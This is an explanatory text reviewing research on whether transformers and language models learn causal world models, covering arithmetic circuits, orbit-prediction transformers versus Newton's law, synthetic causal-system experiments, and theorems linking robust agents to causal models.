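Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a rule that gives the wrong answer for at least one input. This is too strict for a whole model, because even a person who knows how to carry sometimes slips. A more useful test is which inputs the method would cover if every part worked as intended. Haiku's table of last digits covers every pair of whole numbers, and the schoolbook method uses the same table. The weak part is the estimate, which must be within 5 of the answer. That is feasible for two-digit numbers but would take extraordinary precision for ten-digit ones, whereas carrying works for numbers of any length. Haiku's method is therefore unfamiliar but general for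 short sums, and would become a heuristic for long ones.

Reuse across tasks is further evidence of a general procedure. Haiku's feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also responds in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of academic references, it helped predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36. When researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. Along with the neurons that Llama uses for months and hours, this is one of the clearest examples so far of the sharing that the reuse argument predicts. But reuse doesn't show that a rule is correct, since a model can also apply a bad rule across tasks.

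Errors can help separate a wrong rule from a noisy procedure. Both would cause mistakes when a model compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, but noise should cause errors in either direction, while a wrong rule should cause errors in a direction that depends on the cues. The errors in quantity comparisons look more like the result of a wrong rule, while those in arithmetic look more like noise. Nikankin and colleagues found that the arithmetic problems Llama3-8B got wrong matched slightly more of its heuristic neurons, on average, than the ones it got right. The model therefore didn't lack rules for the problems it got wrong, but the neurons supported the right answer slightly less strongly.

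Llama-3.1-8B's errors with months are predictable but have a different source. They occur mostly when the answer passes the end of the year, as with two months after December. In many of these errors, the model adds correctly but fails to convert the total into a month. When Feucht and colleagues patched the results of month questions that the model had got wrong into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total 63% of the time. For twenty months after October, for example, it could reach 30 and still name the wrong month. This is evidence against the explanation that the model memorised the easy cases and can't add.

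## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

The schoolbook method of addition and Haiku's two paths lead to the same sum, and neither method causes the other. The contrast is sharper for planetary motion, which has two famous and accurate accounts, only one of which gives the cause. A network that predicts orbits well may have learned either account.

### Ellipses and forces

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry predicted orbits very precisely, but it did not explain why planets follow ellipses, and it was no help with other problems. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between the planet and the sun,

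*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. This force keeps bending the planet's path away from a straight line, and the ellipse follows mathematically. The same law also covers tides, falling stones and the pull of one planet on another. In terms of the four levels, the shape of an orbit belongs to the wider dynamics, and the law of gravity is the root cause.

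### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues, whose inductive bias probe gave the mixed results on Othello, trained a transformer on Kepler's task and then tested whether it had learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star between half and five times the sun's mass. They recorded the positions of the star and planets every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. The 20 billion tokens of training data contained coordinates and a marker for the length of the interval, but no masses, speeds or forces.

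The transformer had 109 million parameters and learned to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

### The probe for continuous states

In Newtonian mechanics, six numbers determine how a planet will move around its star: two for its relative position, two for its relative velocity, and the two masses. These numbers are the state, like the arrangement of discs in Othello. A network that reasons from the state should treat two moments alike if their states are alike, even if they come from different solar systems.

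To test this, the experimenters made up 100 small tasks. The answer to each was a random weighted sum of the six numbers, and the dataset for a task gave this answer for 100 moments from different orbits. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, then had every copy predict answers for the same unseen moments. If *m*(*x*; *D*) is the prediction for moment *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*, the extrapolative predictability of two moments is

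*I*(*x*, *x′*) = −E[(*m*(*x*; *D*) − *m*(*x′*; *D*))²]

where E is the average over the datasets. The score is near zero if two moments get almost the same prediction in every task, and strongly negative if their predictions differ.

In an invented example with two tasks and three moments, the predictions for A, B and C are 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0 in the first task, and −1.0, −1.1 and 3.0 in the second. Then *I*(A, B) is −0.01 and *I*(A, C) is −12.5, so judging by the predictions, A and B are nearly the same state and C is a different one.

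For comparison, the researchers calculated the same scores for an oracle, a very simple model that receives the six true numbers instead of the coordinates. The transformer's scores should have matched the oracle's if it extrapolated from the state, but they did not. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and its predictions often differed when the states were very similar.

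### Five wrong laws

Random sums are unnatural quantities, so Vafa and colleagues also tested the transformer on force. They fine-tuned it on the orbits of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. Another oracle predicted them well by averaging the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar states.

They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To find out which law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The formulas could combine the masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines, so they could easily have expressed Newton's law. They ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, which they call galaxies.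 In the table, *m*₁ is the planet's mass and *m*₂ the star's.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

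Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. It seems safer to conclude only that the transformer failed to apply Newton's law. All five samples came from one test set and one fine-tuned transformer, which computes a single function. The five unrelated formulas suggest that no short formula fits that function well and that the search for formulas was fitting noise.

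The oracle also had an advantage because it received the planet's mass. The force depends on that mass, but the orbit barely does, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is proportionally harder to move. The transformer saw only orbits, so it could hardly have worked out the mass. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance changes within a system, so two values are enough in principle to work out the rest.

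Another experiment answers the objection better. The researchers trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. Both bodies in these pairs move noticeably, so the coordinates carry information about both masses. The results were nearly identical, and symbolic regression again found a wrong law, with force proportional to *m*₁/exp(*r*).

### Three language models and a list of numbers

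In an appendix, the same study tests OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers could not fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and gave the true strength of the force at 10 of them. The researchers labeled these values "outcomes", without identifying them as forces, and asked the models to predict the other 440. Over five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression confirmed this, although it gave simpler formulas than it had for the transformer.

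For one planet and one sun, the force multiplied by the squared distance is the same everywhere on the orbit. In the paper's example prompt, this product is about 0.0212 at both points where a value is shown. A model that used this pattern could have filled in every missing number.

All three models could almost certainly have stated the law of gravity if asked. They may not have recognised that it applied, or may have recognised this but made mistakes in hundreds of calculations. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It was also small, and the models' developers have all since released stronger ones.

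### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had failed, starting with how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Every token's vector is random at the start of training, so neighbouring bins are initially no more related than distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

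Liu and colleagues took the trained transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released and fitted linear probes to predict each token's coordinate from its vector. The probes had an *R*² of about 0.86, so the vectors contained only a rough map. When they plotted the points of a circular orbit on this map, they got four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map cannot reliably compute the distance *r*, let alone a force that depends on it.

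This can't be the whole explanation, because the same transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, which it could hardly have done without distinguishing nearby positions somewhere. The token vectors may contain the finer detail in a nonlinear form, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, or later layers may reconstruct it.

In smaller experiments on sine waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins *V* and the number of training tokens *D*:

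1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

By this formula, a model with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. The formula breaks down for large datasets, since it predicts an almost perfect map for 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues found that the improvement slows markedly as the data grow. Reducing the number of bins to 128 helped far more than giving each token a longer vector.

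A network can also receive coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions have similar inputs from the start. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to errors that build up as the network generates an orbit. Each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can soon send the planet into the sun or off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training while still requiring the correct next position. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens for every size of dataset. Without noise, they could do worse than tokens on large datasets, which would explain the earlier result.

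### Two positions or a hundred

With these changes, the network learned the orbits accurately, but its activations encoded ellipses better than forces. Liu and colleagues then changed how many earlier positions the network could use.

Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration, which is the rate of change of its velocity, and velocity is the rate of change of position. The equation of motion is therefore second-order, and a planet's position and velocity at one moment determine the rest of its orbit. Two successive positions provide both. If *p*ᵢ is the current position measured from the sun, *r* its distance, *M* the sun's mass and Δ*t* the time between positions, then for short steps

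*p*ᵢ₊₁ ≈ *p*ᵢ + (*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁) − Δ*t*² *GM* *p*ᵢ / *r*³

The first two terms continue the previous movement in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term is the effect of the sun's pull. For example, suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with *GM* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2, has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). It would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199), but the sun's pull reduces the first coordinate by 0.04. The result is (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places, and using earlier positions as well would not improve the prediction.

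The researchers trained transformers on simulated orbits of a single planet, with 100 positions per orbit and shapes from circular to very elongated. They varied the context length (the number of past positions the transformer could use) from 2 to 100. They then used linear probes to search every layer for two groups of quantities. The first group was the strength of the force and its components along the two axes. The second was the length and width of the ellipse and a vector that encodes its direction and elongation. The table gives approximate values of *R*² for the best layer.

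| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the context grew from 2 to 100, the force became steadily harder to read from the model and the ellipse became easier to read. The same architecture can therefore learn something closer to Newton's account when it can use little of the past, and something closer to Kepler's when it can use more.

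The transformers with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects an ellipse fitted to many points less than a force computed from two. A developer who cared only about prediction would therefore choose a long context and get a Keplerian network, which fits ellipses instead of computing forces.

The researchers acknowledge that this evidence comes only from linear probes. Nobody changed the stored force to see whether the predicted position moved accordingly. The case that the two-position network uses the force is still fairly strong, because the network needs something equivalent to the sun's pull to correct a straight-line prediction.

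The experiment was also easier than the original. The sun's mass never varied, so the strength of the force depended only on distance. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied, and a network would need at least a third position to infer how strongly a given star pulls. Half of their systems also used six-month intervals, in which the Earth travels halfway around the sun. The formula for short steps fails badly over such an interval, and an ellipse is much more convenient.

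### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the original transformer did represent force and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the transformer unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. They compared the probe's predicted forces with the true forces on 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions.

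| Method | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged transformer | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning mainly altered the later layers. Speed and distance from the star became harder to read from the neurons that changed most. Internò and colleagues point out that every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and suggest that the transformer could fit such narrow data with a shortcut.

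Their results are direct evidence for a suspicion that the Othello experiments raised, that fine-tuning can bypass or damage what a network already represents.

But the narrow data can explain only part of the original failure. Our solar system has only one sun, so narrow data could explain the failure on its planets. The test that produced the five formulas, however, used a dataset with stars of many different masses, according to Vafa and colleagues. The amount of data may matter too, since Internò and colleagues fitted their probe on 10,000 orbits and the test on our solar system used eight.

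The probe also did not recover Newton's law. The best formula that symbolic regression found for its predictions was 0.1/*r*² plus a remainder made of sine functions. The first term has the right dependence on distance but omits both masses. In the simplest candidate, 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), the force grows with distance. On the real solar system, the probe's correlation with the true force fell to about 0.4 for Venus.

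The unchanged transformer evidently contains a good deal of information about force, but it may never compute force as a separate quantity. A network must compute many nonlinear functions of the coordinates to predict positions, and a linear probe could combine several of them into a fair approximation of the force.

### From coordinates to text

The experiments with short contexts show that a transformer can represent force accurately, so the architecture does not prevent this. In its summary for general readers, *From Kepler to Newton* attributes this success to a few simple assumptions about the physical world rather than to more data or larger models. Ordinary language training makes none of these assumptions. Words have no natural coordinates that could replace tokens, and language models need long contexts because the end of a story may depend on its first page. The researchers chose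 a context of two positions because they already knew that the law was second-order. Someone searching for an unknown law would have to try several context lengths, and the length with the lowest prediction error would be the wrong one.

Learning Newton's account would have given the original transformer little advantage on its training data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another because it is so small, so every simulated orbit is an exact ellipse and Kepler's description is always correct. The reuse argument about kings gives no reason to expect a shared representation of force here, since this network made only one kind of prediction. Representing force would be more useful for a network that also had to predict tides, falling stones and planets that disturb each other's orbits. None of the three studies trained a transformer on such a mixture.

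Text is a mixture of this kind, and it also states the law of gravity explicitly and often. A language model does not have to discover the law from coordinates, so the orbit transformer's failure is poor evidence that language models lack it. But a language model that recites the law may only be repeating what it has read. *NewtonBench* (2025) addresses this with 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. It systematically alters the familiar laws, so a model has to find the altered law by experiment instead of remembering the original.

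The result about tokens applies only partly to language models. They also start with unrelated vectors for different numbers, yet GPT-J and Llama learned to place numbers on accurate circles. Unrelated tokens make it harder but not impossible to learn which values are close together.

The orbit studies are relevant to language models in one respect. Almost perfect predictions of orbits did not require the law of gravity, so a language model may also make accurate predictions about castles without representing the threat from bandits. Representing the threat separately from full barns would improve a model's predictions only for stories that have one without the other, such as a story about a rich valley that no raider can reach.

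## Small models trained on text from a known causal system

In the orbit studies, the training data covered only planets moving undisturbed. Ordinary text also describes what happened when people changed things, and a model might learn about causes from those descriptions. To test this, researchers define a small causal system, generate text from it and train a model on that text. Because they defined the system, they know the right answer to every causal question about it, including questions the text never answers.

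### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, stating how its causes and a random noise term produce it. As an invented example, let *Z* be the size of a village's harvest, *X* the size of its harvest festival and *Y* the number of raids, each measured from its average:

*Z* = noise

*X* = *Z* + noise

*Y* = 2*Z* + noise

The noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. A good harvest leads to a bigger festival and more raids, but the festival itself does not attract bandits.

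The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of causal question, often called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing means using an observation of one variable to infer another. Half the variation in *X* comes from the harvest and half from noise, so a festival one unit above average suggests a harvest half a unit above average. The expected number of raids is then higher by 2 × 0.5 = 1.

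A question about doing asks what happens if someone sets a variable. If the king orders a festival one unit above average, his order replaces the equation for *X* with *X* = 1. The harvest stays the same, and so does the expected number of raids. With "do" marking a value that someone has set,

E[*Y* | *X* = 1] = 1, but E[*Y* | do(*X* = 1)] = 0

A question about imagining, or counterfactual question, is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Let *X* now be the number of raids in a year and *Y* the number of guards the village hires, with *X* = noise and *Y* = 2*X* + noise. In one year *X* was 1 and *Y* was 3, so the noise in *Y* was 3 − 2 = 1. If *X* had been 0 that year, the noise would still have been 1, so *Y* would have been 1. For a year about which nothing is known, setting *X* to 0 gives an expected *Y* of 0. The counterfactual answer is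 higher because it includes the extra guard the village hired that year for other reasons.

Knowing the answers to one kind of question is generally not enough to answer the next kind. Suppose *X* and *U* are fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1. In the first system, *Y* equals *U*. In the second, *Y* is 1 when *X* and *U* differ and 0 when they match. In both systems, *Y* is 1 half the time, whatever value an experimenter gives *X*. But if *X* and *Y* were both 1 on a particular occasion, the systems differ on what would have happened had *X* been 0. *Y* would still have been 1 in the first system, but it would have been 0 in the second.

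### Counterfactuals that the training text left out

Pearl argued in 2018 that networks trained to predict passively observed data can learn only associations. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) accept his distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals but reject this conclusion, because passively received data can still describe interventions. In *Alice in Wonderland*, for instance, Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks, then works out what she could do if a cake made her larger or smaller.

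They tested this with systems of four variables. Each variable was the sum of a constant, a little noise and the earlier variables, each multiplied by a weight:

*V*ⱼ = *U*ⱼ + *w*ⱼⱼ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ (for *i* < *j*)

Every *w* was −1, 0 or 1, so the four constants and six weights between variables gave 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems. Each system had a four-letter label, such as "ARTQ".

The training text contained two kinds of string. Data strings gave a system's label, which variables were set by intervention (zero to two), and one noisy sample of the results. Inference strings gave a system's label, some observations and interventions, and the correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation of each variable. For 1,000 randomly chosen systems, the text included only data strings. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer for 300 rounds of about 1.2 million strings each.

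The transformer then answered counterfactual questions about both groups of systems. Its predicted means were off by an average of 0.017 for systems with both kinds of string and 0.016 for those with only data strings, where always guessing the average answer gave an error of 2.237. The numbers in the text had only one decimal place, so the model could hardly have done better.

The model cannot have memorised the answers for the 1,000 systems, because the text did not contain them. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it combined what it had learned about each system with a general method of counterfactual inference. The model clearly succeeded at the kind of transfer that failed with the invented facts about Russ and Hay. This difference is expected under the reuse argument, since a system's weights affect every string about it.

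The result is consistent with Pearl's hierarchy because every system had the same simple form, so enough experiments on one system would determine its weights and therefore its counterfactuals. The model also did not have to work out the direction of causation for each system, which is a hard part of causal discovery. In all 59,049 systems, a variable could affect only higher-numbered variables, and the model could learn this rule once.

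### Changing a weight inside the model

The researchers also trained linear probes to read each weight from the activations at the end of a system's label. They used 57,049 systems for training and 1,000 others for testing. From about layer 5, many weights could be read more accurately than by guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The probes read the constant for *V*₁ almost perfectly, but for each of the other nine, accuracy at the best layer was only 50% to 77%.

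The model's answers were much more accurate than this, so it must have had better information about the weights than the probes could find. It may store some weights in a form that linear probes miss, as with the colours of discs in Othello-GPT. It may also compute some weights only at later tokens, when a question requires them.

To test whether the model uses the information the probes read, the researchers adjusted its activations in layer 3 until the probe's output for one weight, *w*₁₂, changed from 0 to 1. The model's predictions for all four variables then matched the correct answers for a system with that weight. But the shorter of their two papers shows only one edit, and the layer-3 probe for *w*₁₂ was right only about 40% of the time. A success rate over many edits would be more convincing.

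### What a robot's program means

Code has an exact causal structure too, since each instruction changes the state of the machine that runs it. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, used programs that steer a robot around an 8×8 grid. Each program had 6 to 10 instructions, which could move the robot forward, turn it left or right, or make it put down or pick up a marker. Each training example showed the grid before the program ran, the grid afterwards, and then the program, but none of the grid's intermediate states.

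A transformer with 350 million parameters, trained on a million examples, learned to write a correct program for 92.4% of unfamiliar pairs of grids. Keeping track of the robot would help with this task. For example, if the robot is one square short of its final position and facing the right way, the last instruction is probably "move".

The researchers probed the activations after each instruction for the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether it faced a rock. As in other probing experiments, the probe might compute these facts itself, in this case by decoding the instructions from the activations and running the program.

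To separate the probe's contribution from the model's, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean. In the control, "turn right" makes the robot turn left, "turn left" makes it move forward and "move" makes it turn right. They computed the robot's positions under these meanings and trained a new probe to predict them from the same activations. If the probe has to run the program itself, both tasks should be equally hard. If positions under the real meanings are easier to predict, the model must have contributed something, because it learned from programs that ran with those meanings.

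The table gives approximate results for the most flexible probe. The training data included final grids only for sequences of 6 to 10 instructions.

| Instructions so far | Accuracy, real meanings | Lead over changed meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | 51% | 15 points |
| 1 to 5, or 11 to 15 | 58% | 7 points |

Accuracy alone would suggest that the model knew more about the program lengths it had not seen than about those it had. The control reverses this comparison and shows that probes could reach most of the accuracy without the real meanings. Accuracy was still higher with the real meanings than in the control, which is evidence that the model learned something about them. A proof in the paper shows that, under its assumptions, this difference cannot overstate the model's contribution. Probes trained on one group of lengths and tested on the other also did better with the real meanings.

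The lead depends on the choice of control, and it was close to zero when the researchers swapped only "turn left" and "turn right". This swap usually just mirrors the robot's path, so the new positions are almost as easy to work out from the activations as the real ones. The researchers therefore argue that a failure with one valid control is not evidence against the model.

The researchers also found flaws in their own 2023 study. It probed the model on programs the model had written after seeing the final grid, so the activations could contain clues about the real outcome regardless of what the model had learned. One control also redefined the marker instructions, which do not move the robot, so that they turned it. This made the control task harder and could have given the original task a false advantage over the control. The 2024 study used random programs and replaced the final grid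 with a copy of the starting one.

Hewitt and Liang's random labels check whether the probe is memorising words, while this control checks whether the probe is computing the answer itself. However, it requires researchers to know how the text would differ if its causes were different, which is rarely possible outside artificial languages. Nobody edited the model's representation of the robot's position, so it is unclear whether the model uses this information to write programs.

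### Single mechanisms and longer chains

Other studies with artificial data have found that small transformers learn some of the statistical patterns that causation produces. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) trained 45 networks, each with two blocks of one attention head, on sequences whose tokens had hidden common causes. When two effects share a single cause, observing one helps predict the other only if the cause is unknown. The networks' predictions followed this rule, even in contexts held out of training. *Models with a Cause* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2026) found that transformers learned similar independence relations from artificial text. They did this by ranking outcomes by probability, without learning exact probabilities.

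A model can respect such relations in its predictions without containing a causal graph that someone can read off. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (2026) reports two early findings that proved less robust under further testing. The weights of a network trained to forecast artificial time series had seemed to show which series influenced which, and training on interventions had seemed to make this effect stronger.

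The results for language models are also mixed. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, presented at a 2026 workshop, fine-tuned models on descriptions of events in invented worlds. Every variable in these worlds was true or false, and a logical rule determined its value from the values of its causes. For instance, an alarm might ring if the door is open and the power is on. The researchers then tested the models on simple predictions, questions about seeing and questions about doing.

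The models learned individual rules and could handle changes in how often different situations occurred if training had included some examples of the new mix. But they had trouble combining rules into chains they had not seen and applying what they had learned to scenarios with a new structure or to related tasks. A model might learn that an open door sets off the alarm and that the alarm wakes the guard, yet fail to predict that opening the door wakes the guard. The researchers conclude that the models learn local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole system.

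Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer did apply what it learned from data strings to counterfactual questions, which seems to contradict this. But it had been trained on counterfactuals from 58,049 other systems, and the test systems had exactly the same form, so it never had to handle a fifth variable or a new kind of rule. The language models failed on new structures, which the transformer's test did not include. Both results fit a learner that can generalise well within a form it was trained on, but generalises badly outside it.

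### What robust decisions require

In these experiments, researchers looked for a causal model in particular networks. Richens and Everitt (*Robust agents learn causal world models*, 2024) instead asked when an agent must have learned one, however it was built or trained. They considered an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff, or utility, that depends on the decision and the state of its environment. The agent's regret is the difference between the expected utility of the best possible policy and its own expected utility.

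Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The decision does not affect the environment. A diagnosis, for example, leaves the disease as it was.
- The best decision depends on how likely the different states of the environment are. Otherwise the agent could ignore the environment.
- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions on the variables in the environment. A local intervention forces one variable to a value, or transforms it by a fixed rule, without consulting the other variables.
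- The agent knows which intervention has taken place but gets no chance to retrain. Not knowing would only make its task harder.

Under these conditions, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of every variable that influences the utility, in almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable never affects the expected utility. The recovered model is exact when regret is zero. For small regret, its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximate causal model can work out decisions with low regret.

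The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its bet. Suppose an agent bets on whether a village has a wall. Someone sends raiders to the village with probability *q* and otherwise demolishes any wall. If *p* is the chance that a village with raiders builds a wall, the chance of a wall is *qp*, and the agent should bet on a wall only while *qp* is above 0.5. If it changes its bet when *q* falls to 0.625, then *p* must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. A similar procedure with raiders kept away gives the chance of a wall without them, and the difference between the two chances is the effect of raiders on walls.

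Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To make good decisions there, and after every other such change, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

### Why low loss on text is not enough

A language model in training roughly meets the condition that decisions don't affect the environment, because its predictions don't change the text. But the theorem also requires good decisions under a very large set of changes, and training tests the model on only one distribution.

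Two different causal systems can produce data with the same distribution. In the first, *X* is noise and *Y* = 2*X* + noise, where both noise terms have a variance of 1, so *Y* has a variance of 5. In the second, *Y* causes *X*. *Y* is noise with a variance of 5, and *X* = 0.4*Y* + noise with a variance of 0.2. In both systems *X* has a variance of 1 and its covariance with *Y* is 2, so if the noise is normally distributed, the data have the same distribution and any predictor has the same expected loss on both. But setting *X* to 1 gives an expected *Y* of 2 in the first system and 0 in the second. A model could therefore reach the lowest possible loss without being able to predict the effect of an intervention.

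*CausalNTP* (2026) treats training text as samples from a causal system, with the variables listed either in causal order, where causes come before their effects, or in some other order. Both theory and experiments showed that the choice of order is not enough to make ordinary next-token prediction learn causal predictors. The paper proposes changing the training objective so that the model's predictions from text in another order have to match its predictions from text in causal order.

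The theorem does not apply to language models, although the best argument in their favour is that their training text is not purely observational. It describes experiments, famines, invasions and new laws, and it states many causal claims outright. It may well contain enough information to determine which way a cause runs, but that does not force a model to learn it. Training minimises an average, and a wrong prediction about a valley whose crop rots within a day adds almost nothing to that average if such valleys are rare, whereas the theorem requires low regret there too.

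Richens and Everitt have a similar reservation about agents. Training across many environments rewards learning a causal model, but a simple reward may not be enough to produce one. No training can produce one if the data don't determine the causes.

An agent that met every condition might still lack the shared structure that the sceptic about kings asks for. The theorem proves only that someone could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, which would be possible even if the agent took every decision from a lookup table.

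### Agents that pursue many goals

A related theorem covers agents whose actions do change their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which the chance *P* of reaching a given next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent sees the state, can get from any state to any other, and receives goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, including choices between two such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate of each chance *P* with an error of at most

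√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose the agent handles goals with up to 101 sub-goals and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. If an action has a 50% chance of leading to a certain state, that chance can be estimated from the agent's choices to within 10 percentage points. If the chance is 1%, the error could be as large as about 2 percentage points, twice the chance itself, so the agent may know nothing about rare events. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers estimated the chances with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

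The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only goals they must reach with their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but knowing this does not determine any particular probability. A next-token predictor does learn probabilities, since its output consists of them, but they are probabilities of words, and the theorem does not establish what they imply about the things the words describe.

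Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) deals with agents that see only part of their environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension of the 2024 theorem to decisions that affect the environment.

The model guaranteed by the 2025 theorem also contains less causal information than the one from 2024. It gives the probability of each complete next state, but these probabilities generally don't determine whether one part of that state caused another. An agent could know exactly how likely it is that a big festival and a raid occur together after each of its actions, and plan well for any goal, without knowing whether either causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more causal knowledge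 than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment.

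## Large models that explain a cause and then have to use it

Unlike networks trained on artificial strings, a large language model has encountered the claim that smoking causes cancer many times in its training text, and it can repeat the claim without inferring anything. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with altitude and temperature. A learner could learn that altitude affects temperature by collecting measurements from cities and mountains and working out which variable drives the other, or by reading an encyclopedia article. Either way, it can then state the same fact, so asking for the fact doesn't reveal how the learner got it.

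### The parrot argument

In Pearl's hierarchy, observations (seeing) generally can't determine the effects of an intervention (doing) without assumptions about the causes. A language model only observes text, yet it often answers causal questions correctly. Zečević and colleagues explain this by arguing that the text can itself contain the causal assumptions.

Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, three fair coins determine each country's wealth, chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes. The first coin makes the country rich or poor. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if the second coin lands heads, and wins many prizes if the third does. A poor country does neither.

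Suppose a country's chance of winning many prizes is 1/4, but 1/2 among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, because they are all rich. If a government made everyone eat more chocolate, the chance would stay at 1/4. Someone with only the figures for chocolate and prizes couldn't tell which number applies to the policy, but someone who had read that wealth causes both could. Zečević and colleagues treat statements like "wealth causes both" as the output of a second causal model, a "meta" model. Observing that output is enough to answer questions about interventions in the first model, which relates wealth, chocolate and prizes.

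They conjecture from this that language models answer causal questions correctly only because the training text contained the relevant facts and repeating them minimised the training error. Such a model, which they call a causal parrot, would also repeat its sources' errors.

They admit that a proof is probably infeasible, because it would require identifying where the facts in the training text came from and showing that repeating them gives the lowest error. Their experiments test only how models answer. For six small systems with known causes, they asked GPT-3 and other models whether each variable caused each of the others, using five wordings of the question. GPT-3's answers changed considerably with the wording.

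They also built an "artificial parrot" that answered each question by finding the most similar sentence in a collection of 165,670. The sentences were based on a database of causal facts, and half had cause and effect swapped. The parrot did about as well as GPT-3. Asked whether driving style affects remaining fuel, it usually found a sentence linking driving to a lack of fuel. With one wording, it found the reversed sentence, in which a lack of fuel causes driving, and gave the wrong answer. The experiment shows that a lookup can perform about as well as GPT-3, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 works that way.

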